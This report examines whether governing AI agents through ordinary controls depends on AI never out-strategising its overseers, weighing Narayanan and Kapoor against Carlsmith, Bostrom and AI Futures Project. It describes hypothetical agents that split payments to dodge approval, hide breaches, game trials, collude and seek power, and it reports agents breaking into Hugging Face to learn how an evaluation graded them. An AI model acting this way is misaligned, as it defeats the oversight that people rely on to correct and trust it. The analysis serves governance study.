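# Does governing AI agents by ordinary means depend on their never out-strategising us?

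## What the question asks

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a person and carries out the steps towards it with little further instruction. Most current agents combine a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with software that lets it open files, run code, send messages or spend money. Societies have long dealt with powerful machines and with people who act on others' behalf. They control both in much the same ways, through permissions, monitoring, audits, liability, licences and adoption in stages. Together, these methods can be called "ordinary precedent".

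Some writers think ordinary precedent is enough for governing AI agents too. Their critics reply that people devised these controls for opponents who might cheat but could not reliably out-plan everybody who was checking. They conclude that the case for governing AI by ordinary precedent fails if AI systems become better strategists than the people and institutions that oversee them. This report calls that the dependence claim. Whether it is true depends on what a few words mean, and both sides tend to use those words loosely.

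### Agents and ordinary controls

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use four properties: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much the system can change its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality. These properties vary separately. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, pursues a hard goal in a very limited environment, while a Waymo driverless car acts on real streets but does a single job. Autonomy ranges from performing one automated task to full autonomy, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard as generally undesirable because it means the person the agent works for has lost control of it. So the practical dispute is about agents between these extremes, who sets their limits, and whether those limits hold.

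Governments have begun to write down limits on AI agents. In January 2026 Singapore launched a framework that the ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes as the first in the world to give businesses a comprehensive guide to deploying agents. It recommends ordinary controls. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should restrict an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, set the points at which a human must give approval, test the agent, and let it reach only services on an approved list. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* adds that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

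A firm might let an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and releases the money. It can spend up to $5,000 at a time without approval, but a named employee must approve any larger payment and any payment to a new supplier. A log that the agent cannot edit records every transaction, and an auditor samples the log each quarter. If the agent pays a fraudster, the firm bears the loss. An unpaid supplier sues the firm, since nobody can sue the software. The figures are invented, but firms already treat junior accounts staff in more or less this way.

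The agent is governable if the firm can keep it within these limits and can detect, stop and repair breaches before they become irreversible. A governable agent can still make mistakes. If it sends $4,000 to the wrong supplier in January, the auditor finds the error in March and the supplier returns the money in April, the control system has worked even though the limits failed once.

The best-known case for treating AI this way is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. Their list of controls is longer than Singapore's and includes circuit breakers that halt operations when a safety threshold is crossed, "least privilege", which means giving each actor only the access its task requires, and designs that make an agent's actions reversible. Ordinary controls can also be severe. Cruise, a driverless-car company, lost its licence,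 and Narayanan and Kapoor say this is a big part of why it fell behind Waymo.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan give a usable account of what would fall outside ordinary precedent. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. They put American export controls on chips towards the modest end of this spectrum.

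### Strategic capability and superiority

Suppose now that the payments agent is good at getting round people. If its training rewarded paying every invoice on time, the approval step is an obstacle, and the agent could try to avoid it without any malice. It could split a $20,000 payment into five of $4,000 (planning), work out which transactions the auditor is likely to sample (forecasting), word a request so that the approver accepts it with little scrutiny (persuasion), enter a misleading description in the invoice file (concealment), or arrange with the supplier's agent to send smaller bills (coordination). Dishonest bookkeepers have tried all of these tactics. The five skills together make up strategic capability, which is skill at reaching goals over time against others who respond.

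Strategic capability involves anticipating and responding to what others do, which distinguishes it from speed and knowledge. An agent that clears ten thousand invoices a minute is fast, but a simple filter running at the same pace can catch its duplicates. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about nuclear reactors, where automated tools handle the fast part and people keep control of the whole. Similarly, an agent could know every tax code without knowing how to get a payment past a suspicious approver.

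Skill at single tasks also differs from strategy. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic believes he has found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of its chatbot Claude. The claim is unverified. Even a correct proof, though historic, would be very weak evidence about strategy, because proving a theorem involves no opponent who responds. Chess is a harder case because it does involve one, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it, but the program's strategy is limited to the game.

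Their essay also distinguishes capability from power. Capability is what a system could do with access and resources, and power is its actual ability to change its surroundings. If the firm cuts the payments agent's spending limit to zero, the agent keeps all of its capability but loses nearly all of its power, though it can still write to the approver.

Strategic superiority is a lead in strategic capability over the actual overseer, including its tools, that is large enough to defeat the overseer's controls reliably. An agent might fool one tired employee nine times in ten and still lose to the firm, if the firm also has a second AI system that screens payments, a bank with its own fraud checks and an outside auditor. The overseer includes all of these, and the state behind them. Because superiority depends on who is checking the system, testing a model on its own could not establish it.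 The same agent could be strategically superior to a family business but not to a central bank.

Most of the public argument instead uses the word "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition compares the system with humans, without mentioning any AI they may have to help them. A system well short of superintelligence might therefore be strategically superior to an overseer with poor tools, while a superintelligence might not be strategically superior to overseers whose own AI systems are about as good. Proving that superintelligence is impossible would not prove that strategic superiority is impossible.

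Some serious people expect AI systems to be superior even to well-equipped overseers. In lectures included in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, describes advantages that AI systems could have over humanity in fields including hacking, politics and persuasion. He thinks a swarm of them might try to overthrow a government and succeed, even though the government could use all of a state's resources against them.

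### Necessary and sufficient

A premise is necessary to an argument if the argument fails without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the conclusion by itself. Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run but not sufficient, because the car also needs a charged battery. Some premises are neither necessary nor sufficient, and removing them does not weaken the argument.

The question is whether the argument that ordinary precedent keeps AI systems governable needs the premise that they will not become strategically superior to their overseers. The dependence claim is that it does. The claim that this premise is enough for control is separate, and a person can accept either claim and reject the other.

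If the payments agent is clumsy and the firm never switched on the logs, the premise that agents never out-strategise us is true, but the agent is still ungoverned. The premise is therefore not enough. A second agent might be able to outwit everyone in the firm, but only be able to pay the exact sum due to one of forty suppliers on a list it cannot alter. The premise would then be false and the agent would be governed anyway. This assumes that such a restriction can work for useful agents and hold against an agent that tries to get around it, which is a big assumption.

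A real incident bears on sufficiency. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), an essay from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argues that known control methods would have prevented the break-in and that OpenAI had not used them. If that is right, control failed against agents that a competent overseer could have controlled. The essay also concedes that controlling agents is "not a solved problem" and will keep pace with their capabilities only if companies invest in it. Neither the incident nor the essay settles whether the same methods would work against a superior strategist.

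The dependence claim concerns an argument, and an argument can fail even if its conclusion is true. A strategically superior system might behave well because its developers succeeded at alignment, meaning that they made its aims or dispositions match what they intended. People might then be safe, but the spending limit and the quarterly audit would have contributed little to their safety, and nobody could cite the history of railways or aviation as the reason for confidence.

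### Three answers

Writers who favour governing AI by ordinary means respond to claims about superintelligence in one of three ways. Some dismiss the claims, arguing that such systems are impossible or that the term has no clear meaning. Others defer them, proposing to govern current systems now and reconsider the claims later. Others concede that AI will become enormously capable but argue that people can stay in control. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* is a clear example of dismissal. It treats the prospect of machines taking over as a science-fiction trope and calls for AI to have standards and regulators like those for railways, aviation and nuclear energy.

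Not all of these answers conflict with the dependence claim. A writer who dismisses superior systems can agree that audits would be useless against one, because they expect none to appear. A writer who defers the question can also accept the claim, provided they are confident in ordinary controls only for the period before such a system appears. Conceding can conflict with the claim, depending on how much the writer concedes. A writer can grant that capabilities will keep rising but deny that AI systems will pull ahead of people who use AI themselves. Only someone who grants that AI systems will become superior, and still expects ordinary controls to hold, has to reject the claim.

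*AI as Normal Technology* gives all three answers. In the introduction, Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". A few paragraphs later they ask what comes after the world of advanced AI that they describe, and defer the question by answering "We do not know". In the second part they accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and propose limiting the power that AI systems acquire. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticises all three answers. The six theses it attacks include that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", that control without alignment is enough, and that nobody should prepare for risks that are not immediate.

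All three are consistent with one another. If AI makes its users more capable as fast as it improves, capabilities could rise for ever without any system gaining a lead over its overseers. But the essay's case for control then relies on no system gaining such a lead. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to admitting this when they write that the control problem is "much more tractable" if AI systems "will not be meaningfully more capable than humans acting with AI assistance", especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded.

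That sentence has the form "if there is no lead, control is easier". Strictly, it doesn't claim that the premise is necessary for control, since control may be harder but still possible when there is a lead. Nor does it claim that the premise is sufficient, since a more tractable problem may still go unsolved. The preceding sentence does point towards necessity, though, because there the paper likens controlling a presumed superintelligence to keeping a "galaxy brain" in a box and calls the prospect terrifying.

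Their later statements differ on whether the thesis would hold if AI systems could improve themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says it would, because many limits on a system's power lie outside the system and better technical design cannot remove them. In a footnote, however, they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI, which builds better AI again) is achieved. By July 2026 this qualification was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement.

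## The case that ordinary controls fail against a superior strategist

Narayanan's "unless and until" concedes that some development in AI could end the usefulness of ordinary controls. It doesn't explain why controls that cope with fraudsters, careless firms and nuclear reactors would stop working against a better strategist. Critics of ordinary precedent do have an explanation, and in its strongest form it runs like this:

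1. Every ordinary control works because the overseer can do at least one of four things: detect a breach, sanction whoever is responsible, restrict what an agent can do, or recover from the damage.
2. An agent with a large enough lead in strategic capability could defeat all four.
3. Some agents with that lead would have aims that conflict with the overseer's, and so would have a reason to defeat them.
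4. Ordinary controls therefore keep AI governable only as long as no such agent is at work.

AI Futures Project holds something close to this view. It values control while AI systems are near human level, because control gives people time to find better methods, and it accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak. It expects control to break down once AI systems move beyond near-human level.

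Writers who dismiss or defer the prospect of superior agents can accept all four lines without believing that such an agent will exist. Writers who concede the prospect have to deny a premise. Those who propose to limit AI systems' power deny the second premise, because they think restrictions can hold however clever the agent is. Those who rely on law and bargains deny the third, because they expect a superior agent to find that keeping the rules is in its interest.

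The second premise is that an agent skilled enough at planning, persuading and concealing would get past any control that people would accept on a useful system. This can seem true by the definition of strategic superiority, but it could be false, because a superior strategist may still lack the means to win. A chess grandmaster left with only a king, for example, cannot checkmate a beginner. Testing the premise therefore means checking what each control relies on.

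### What each control takes for granted

The payments agent can spend up to $5,000 without approval because somebody at the firm chose that limit. The limit protects the firm only if that person foresaw which payments could do harm, and if the agent cannot get anyone to change it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The client pays Bob for his work, keeps him away from the company's bank account and relies on the law to discourage theft. Bob's aims differ from the client's, and usually this does no harm, but the arrangement depends on how capable he is. If he were a better hacker, he might get into the account without the client knowing, and if he were better at avoiding detection, the law would discourage him less. Carlsmith concludes that security,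 monitoring and enforcement would have to improve along with the most capable systems, though he adds that people could use other AI systems to help.

Permissions are probably the ordinary control that depends least on out-thinking the agent. An agent cannot spend money that isn't in its account, however well it plans. But a firm gets more from an agent that can choose suppliers, negotiate prices and sign contracts, and each of those permissions covers many actions that nobody has listed in advance.

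Monitoring depends on the overseer recognising a breach when they see it. In one experiment that Carlsmith describes, researchers used human feedback to train an AI system to grasp an object, but it learned to move its hand so that it only looked to the human as if it was grasping. That system was far too simple to have a strategy. An overseer who cannot follow a system's work has to judge it by how it looks, and a good strategist could deliberately make a breach look like acceptable work.

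The monitor also has to be on the overseer's side. AI Futures Project points out that everyday cybersecurity relies on this, since a spam filter is not plotting against its user. It also assumes that attackers will spend less than a state would and that hackers never fully escape the law. Intelligence agencies cannot assume so much. The CIA no doubt has excellent cybersecurity, but it still has to worry about whether its own staff are Russian spies. AI Futures Project infers that against a superior adversary, the system's loyalty (its alignment) matters more than the quality of the security measures. The comparison seems to support a slightly weaker conclusion. Besides vetting their staff, intelligence agencies divide up secrets, cross-check reports and prosecute traitors. These ordinary controls are expensive and sometimes fail for years, but the agencies have survived some very damaging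 moles.

Liability depends on a party with something to lose and a court that can make it pay. It can be a strong incentive: Carlsmith cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners led to about $20 billion in direct costs, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. When an AI agent causes the harm, though, it is the firm that pays, so liability controls the agent only if a careful firm could have controlled it. If no amount of care is enough, the threat of a lawsuit might still persuade a firm to leave the agent switched off, but it would not stop one already running. The damage could also exceed what anyone can pay. Carlsmith's threshold for "high-impact" power-seeking is a trillion dollars of harm, which is more than almost any company is worth.

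Staged adoption, which gives a system more to do as it proves itself, assumes that good conduct in trials predicts good conduct later. Engineers can make that assumption about aircraft because, as Carlsmith says, a plane never tries to appear safer than it is. An agent might understand that it is on trial and that passing would give it more influence. It would then have a reason to behave well whatever its aims, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards. Something similar can happen without any understanding. Carlsmith retells the story of the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated. Ofria measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating there. When he randomised the test to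 disguise it, they evolved another way to pass.

Good trial results also make it hard to stop at an early stage. Carlsmith imagines scientists who engineer a species of chimpanzee much smarter than people, keep the animals in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. If a pandemic broke out and the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine, he expects strong pressure to use them, even from people who knew the chimpanzees might seize power given the chance.

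Finally, staged adoption needs each failure along the way to be survivable. People made flying safe over decades by investigating crashes and changing the design of planes. Carlsmith thinks a capable agent that seeks power is more like an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory, because it becomes harder to contain the longer it spreads. He doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, since weaker systems could plausibly fail first in ways that people can correct, and frightening incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors. But he expects fewer of these warnings as systems improve, because a system that forecasts better will make fewer attempts that people catch. Penalising a system for lying may even teach it to avoid only the lies people can detect.

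### When punishment stops deterring

Deterrence can collapse while the rules and the penalties stay exactly the same, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose an agent weighs up a breach as a rational offender would. It gains g from the breach. The overseer has probability p of detecting it, and then imposes a sanction that costs the agent s, perhaps by shutting it down or taking away its access. There is also a probability q that the agent disables the sanctioner before the sanction arrives. Deterrence holds if the sanction the agent should expect is at least as large as the gain:

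p(1 − q)s ≥ g

Let p be 0.3, s be 100 and g be 10, with s and g in whatever units the agent cares about. If the agent has no chance of disabling the sanctioner (q = 0), the expected sanction is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which exceeds the gain of 10 and deters the breach. At q = 0.5 the expected sanction falls to 15, which is still enough. Deterrence fails once q exceeds two-thirds, and at q = 0.9 the expected sanction is only 3.

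The obvious remedies don't help much once q is high. At q = 0.9, even certain detection would raise the expected sanction only to 10, equal to the gain. If p stayed at 0.3, the sanction itself would have to be about 333 to match the gain. At q = 0.99 it would have to be more than 3,300, and an overseer may have no penalty that severe, since it can delete an agent only once. Taking back the agent's gains whenever the sanction succeeds raises the tipping point from about 67% to about 70%.

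The same calculation shows that, to escape deterrence by this route, the agent has to disable the sanctioner two times in three. For the payments agent, the sanctioner includes the firm, its bank, the courts and the police. In ordinary life q is close to zero because even a brilliant embezzler cannot disable the courts. Concealment is a much easier route. If the chance of detection drops below 10%, deterrence fails even at q = 0. So of the skills that make up strategic capability, a firm would worry about concealment first, and its overseers could respond by improving their detection.

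The formula also assumes that the agent cares about the sanction and calculates its interests this way. A system indifferent to being shut down would have an s of zero. One with a firm aversion to stealing might never make the calculation.

### Four safeguards in a row

Overseers rarely depend on a single control. A firm might put four safeguards between an agent and a fraudulent payment, each of which lets through 10% of attempts. If the safeguards fail independently, an attempt gets past all four with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. This multiplication is a large part of the appeal of layered defence.

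Suppose that an agent that passes the first safeguard has a 50% chance of passing each of the other three. Its chance of passing all four is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is 1.25%, or 1 in 80. That is 125 times the chance if the safeguards failed independently, yet an auditor who tested them one at a time could still find that each lets through only 10%.

There are good reasons to expect the odds of getting past each safeguard to move together. The safeguards might rely on the same few employees, or on AI monitors that a developer built from the same model. Getting past the first can also be evidence that the agent predicts its overseers accurately, in which case it will probably predict them accurately at the next. AI Futures Project describes the extreme case, in which the AI systems on the defending side are misaligned as well. In its scenario, China and the United States each rely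 on a misaligned AI for protection against the other's, and the two systems make a deal with each other. It acknowledges in a footnote that defence might still work if only some of the systems were misaligned.

Even so, a 1.25% chance of success is poor for an agent that the firm will shut down after one failure. The danger comes from repeated attempts. If many copies of the agent each made one attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded would pass 50% at the 56th, compared with about the 6,900th if the safeguards were independent. Correlated safeguards therefore need an overseer who reacts to the first few failures. Much of the argument's strength comes from the possibility that an agent would wait until it is unlikely to fail.

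### Why an agent would resist control

The third premise is that some superior agents will have goals that differ from their overseers'. An agent that shared its overseer's goals would have no reason to defeat its controls. Bostrom supports the premise with two theses, both of which appear in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's argument map of his 2014 book. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's cognitive abilities are largely independent of its final goals, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as money and computing power.

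Carlsmith relies mainly on the second thesis. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, he writes, but it isn't trying to avoid the clean-up. An agent that wanted power for some further purpose would work against the people trying to stop it. Few of the technologies that ordinary precedent draws on have done that, and computer security is the nearest exception.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador have objected that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution, not of intelligence. This objection doesn't apply to Carlsmith's version of the argument, since he says explicitly that he is not inferring machine ambition from human ambition. Power is useful for most purposes, so an agent with a harmful purpose would have a reason to acquire it even without an urge to dominate.

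A commenter on Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), raises a better objection. They argue that an agent could often do better by selling its labour and buying what it wants, because fighting everybody else takes a lot of resources and might fail. Whether that is right depends largely on how much the agent could gain by force and how likely it would be to escape punishment, which are g and q in the deterrence formula. The third premise therefore depends partly on the second, because weaker controls give an agent with different aims more reason to break them.

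### Beating one overseer and beating all of them

An agent could be strategically superior to a family business and still end up with very little. The business might lose its money, but the bank could freeze the account and the police could investigate. For the failure to be irreversible, the agent would also have to beat the bank, the police and whoever stepped in after them, which in effect means being strategically superior to everyone at once. Bostrom calls a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete domination of the world.

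Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists strategising among the "cognitive superpowers" an AI system could have. He imagines a system that improves itself until it is strongly superintelligent, then uses this superpower to form a robust plan for achieving its long-term goals. It might hide its intentions so that its programmers do not shut it down, and act openly only when it no longer needs to hide. Until then, monitoring would find nothing wrong and the system would do well in trials.

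Bostrom says his conclusion applies at least where the system has no intellectual peers and people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. Much of the dispute over ordinary precedent is about whether those conditions will be met. Overseers who use AI systems about as good as the one they are checking would give it peers, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer their audits and circuit breakers as measures arranged in advance. The Karlsruhe map includes another requirement, that the superintelligence have both the cognitive and the physical means to control the earth's resources. Strategic capability is only the cognitive part. An agent would still have to turn it into power, and people who want to limit AI systems' power hope to stop it at that step.

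Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the bleakest version of this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On that view, no control would be enough, so there is no point in comparing permissions with audits.

Carlsmith's later essay identifies an assumption behind such conclusions. In his reading, Bostrom's book and much of Yudkowsky's writing assume that some AI systems could take over the world very easily, with near-certain success and by many different routes. If so, an agent need not consider what happens if it fails. In the deterrence formula, q is then almost 1 and the size of the sanction hardly matters. Carlsmith uses Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world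 to check and recheck that it has done so. He says the plan would look much less appealing if it carried even a 1% risk that someone would shut the system down and destroy its only paperclip. If takeover is less easy, the agent has to compare what it would gain with what it could get lawfully and what it would lose by failing. Deterrence then matters again, and so do limits on particular routes, because the agent no longer has countless others.

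This seems to be the most important qualification to the dependence claim. A system with a decisive strategic advantage would defeat ordinary controls almost by definition. A system that was merely better at strategy than its overseers might defeat some controls some of the time, and the outcome would then depend on numbers like those in the examples above. Carlsmith argues in his earlier report that a system could outperform the best individual people, even by a wide margin, without outperforming the best organisations equipped with the best technology, including AI systems on their side. He also distinguishes "better than human" from "arbitrarily capable", which people often conflate when they argue about superintelligence.

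His own estimate reflects these doubts. In April 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Both figures are for six steps all happening, from people building capable planning agents to nearly everyone being permanently disempowered, so we can infer little from them about how well ordinary controls would work against a superior agent that already existed.

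Critics of this literature think it neglects institutions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. This criticism has some force against the second premise, because describing an AI's skill can't by itself settle whether that skill can beat institutions. But the review covered only articles in two academic databases, and the researchers acknowledge that books, blogs and commentaries dominate this debate. Most of the best versions of the argument appeared in those forms, so the review is weak evidence about them.

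### Hinton, LeCun and the search for a precedent

In public, people usually argue about this by citing precedents. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has argued that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. His exception is a baby, which in a sense controls its mother. Bostrom similarly compares humanity to the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. LeCun and others reply that leaders direct people cleverer than themselves all the time. Prime ministers have economists working for them, and hospital managers oversee surgeons.

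Hinton's generalisation is weaker than it sounds. Carlsmith calls the same comparison, made with chimpanzees instead of gorillas, suggestive but far from airtight. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or help might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so culture and technology must explain a good deal of human dominance. People can also choose how to build AI systems and what access to give them, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Bostrom accepts this last point and says our one advantage is that we make the first move.

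A baby cannot audit or punish its mother. It gets what it needs because she cares about it. This precedent supports alignment, but it gives no reason to think that permissions and monitoring alone would be enough.

LeCun's reply shows that a leader can control people who know more, but it may not show that a leader can control people who are better strategists. A prime minister may know far less economics than the Treasury's economists but be much better than they are at forming alliances, spotting plots and judging when to act, which are the skills at issue.

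Clever staff also differ from AI agents in ways that make them easier to lead. They share human motives, so a manager knows roughly what they want and fear. They also have rivals of similar ability. A surgeon who tried to take over a hospital would have to get past other surgeons with every reason to object, so the manager does not need to outwit anyone personally. Finally, staff cannot copy themselves. An ambitious official has to recruit accomplices, any of whom might inform on the others, while copies of an AI system could start out with the same aims. Carlsmith thinks copies may be able to share information and coordinate much more effectively than human groups. Large numbers of AI agents can already work together on a forbidden task, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

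Staff have sometimes overthrown the people they worked for. In the year 193 the Praetorian Guard, the bodyguard of the Roman emperors, murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. The guards were not known for superior intellect, but they had swords, access to the palace and the ability to act together. Their example supports limiting what AI systems can reach, and it counts against relying on the loyalty of whoever holds the weapons. It also suggests that LeCun's comparison is most likely to hold among AI systems with different owners and aims, which cannot count on each other's help. No leader has ever had a staff made up of copies of one person, so there is no precedent for AI systems that are copies of one another.

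## Dismissing the premise: the argument that strategic superiority will not arise

Nobody would need such a precedent if no AI system ever became a better strategist than its overseers. Some writers expect that none will, and their best argument is that people will use AI too.

### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the way popular accounts of AI risk often draw intelligence, as a line with simpler animals near one end, humans further along and a future AI system far beyond them. They say intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. In September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they listed among their basic premises that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

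AI Futures Project answers with a parody from Garfinkel and colleagues (2017). *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* uses the standard arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. Size has no single scale either. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. AI Futures Project thinks intelligence works the same way: Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though there may be no fact about whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

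The parody seems right that one thing can have far more of a quality than another, even when the quality is vague and has many dimensions. But it doesn't show that anyone could build an AI system that far ahead of people, and the dispute about control doesn't need a general scale anyway. Chess federations rank players by their results, without any theory of what makes a mind good at chess. Strategic superiority is likewise a matter of results against a particular overseer. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this when they write that whether AI systems' capabilities are humanlike or superhuman is irrelevant to the worry about those systems gaining power. So the dismissal can't rest on the charge of incoherence alone, and needs an argument about how AI systems will compare with the people checking them.

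### Comparing AI with people who use it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but knowledge, tools and technology let them alter the planet's climate. In a sense, this makes them "superintelligent" compared with people without technology. In their view, AI is another of these tools. When it improves, people who use it can do more, so it makes little sense to compare a future AI system with an unaided person.

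Suppose the payments agent learns to word its requests so persuasively that the employee who reviews large payments approves them without proper scrutiny. The employee could paste each request into a second AI model and ask what is wrong with it. If both models improve at the same pace, the agent's better wording might give it no advantage.

The dependence claim should compare AI agents with people who have AI, because an overseer's tools count as part of the overseer. But people with AI have to keep pace as actual overseers, not just as humanity as a whole. A family business may be using a two-year-old model. A company that has just trained the most capable model in the world can check it only with weaker models or copies of the model itself. The overseers closest to the most capable systems might therefore fall behind even if humanity kept pace on average.

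### Forecasting and irreducible error

Even an overseer with modest tools would be safe if there were little room for anyone to outperform it. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are relatively few real-world tasks on which human limitations matter so much that AI can far surpass people, as it did in chess. In many other areas, such as forecasting and persuasion, they argue that chance in the events themselves creates a high "irreducible error", and that people are already close to that limit.

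The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, shows what such a limit looks like. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a government has a true probability of 0.7 of winning an election. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores 0.09 if the government wins and 0.49 if it loses. The expected score is therefore 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and no forecast has a lower one. For a true probability p and a forecast f, the expected score is

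p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The expected Brier score of a forecast is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), where f is the forecast and p is the true probability. Skill can reduce only the first term. If p is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.75 has an expected score of 0.2125, and a perfect forecaster would do better by only 0.0025, or about 1%. It would take roughly 1,300 independent questions like this one for the perfect forecaster's lead to reach twice its standard error.

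A lead that small in Brier score can still be valuable to a strategist. Suppose the less accurate forecaster gives the government a 25% chance of losing, and so charges 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it loses. The true probability is 30%, so a buyer who knows this makes an expected return of 20%. The seller would presumably stop after losing enough money, but an agent that found many such mistakes could gain a lot from an advantage that would barely show up in a forecasting tournament.

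Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They admit that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A poorly calibrated forecaster might, for example, be right only 80% of the time when claiming to be 90% certain.

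The prediction is bolder than the claim about people with AI, because simple automated tools are much weaker than an AI system as good as the one they face. The broader claim could therefore still be true if the prediction failed. Critics sometimes test only the narrower version. *AI and Its Consequences* gives a 60% probability that AI will outperform most trained humans by the end of November 2026, but those humans work without AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* goes further and treats AI as already beating the best human forecasters.

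### Why should the limit be at the human level?

AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit of accuracy at the level people have reached. Human evolution on the African savanna did not select for the most accurate possible forecasts. Forecasting has also improved within living memory. In the 1980s the political scientist Philip Tetlock began the research that identified "superforecasters", a small group of people who predict much better than others, and around 2015 the forecasting platform Metaculus developed better ways of combining many people's forecasts. Someone writing in 1980 would probably have put the limit at professional pundits, and someone writing in 2010 at individual superforecasters. AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and, in a footnote, that people might already be exactly at the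 limit, but it objects that Narayanan and Kapoor offer little evidence that they are.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 that they had never meant a biological limit. They asked whether their critic thought they believed a savanna-dweller brought to the present could predict elections. They did not mean a fixed number either, since better polling improves forecasts and research that uses AI may improve forecasters' training. People can use these improvements too, so both sides of the comparison get better.

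The election example shows that irreducible error depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose new private polls divide the elections that looked like 0.7 into two equal groups, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The lowest expected scores are now 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. Anyone with the polls can reach 0.17, while everyone else can still do no better than 0.21.

This reply answers the point about evolution, but it also changes what the argument relies on. If the limit moves with data and tools, it protects people only if they get the new data and tools at about the same time as the AI systems they oversee. Narayanan and Kapoor have a further reason to think people can keep up. They say the computation in forecasting is fairly simple, so trained teams with simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data, whereas in chess a huge amount of calculation gives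 a decisive advantage.

A study in another field provides some evidence for this. In the 2020 study, led by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and cited in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, 160 teams used data on thousands of families to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple statistical model with a few variables. But every team had the same data. An AI system that could read millions of documents, more than any team could, would in effect have different data, and the study did not test how much that would help.

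### Persuasion and self-interest

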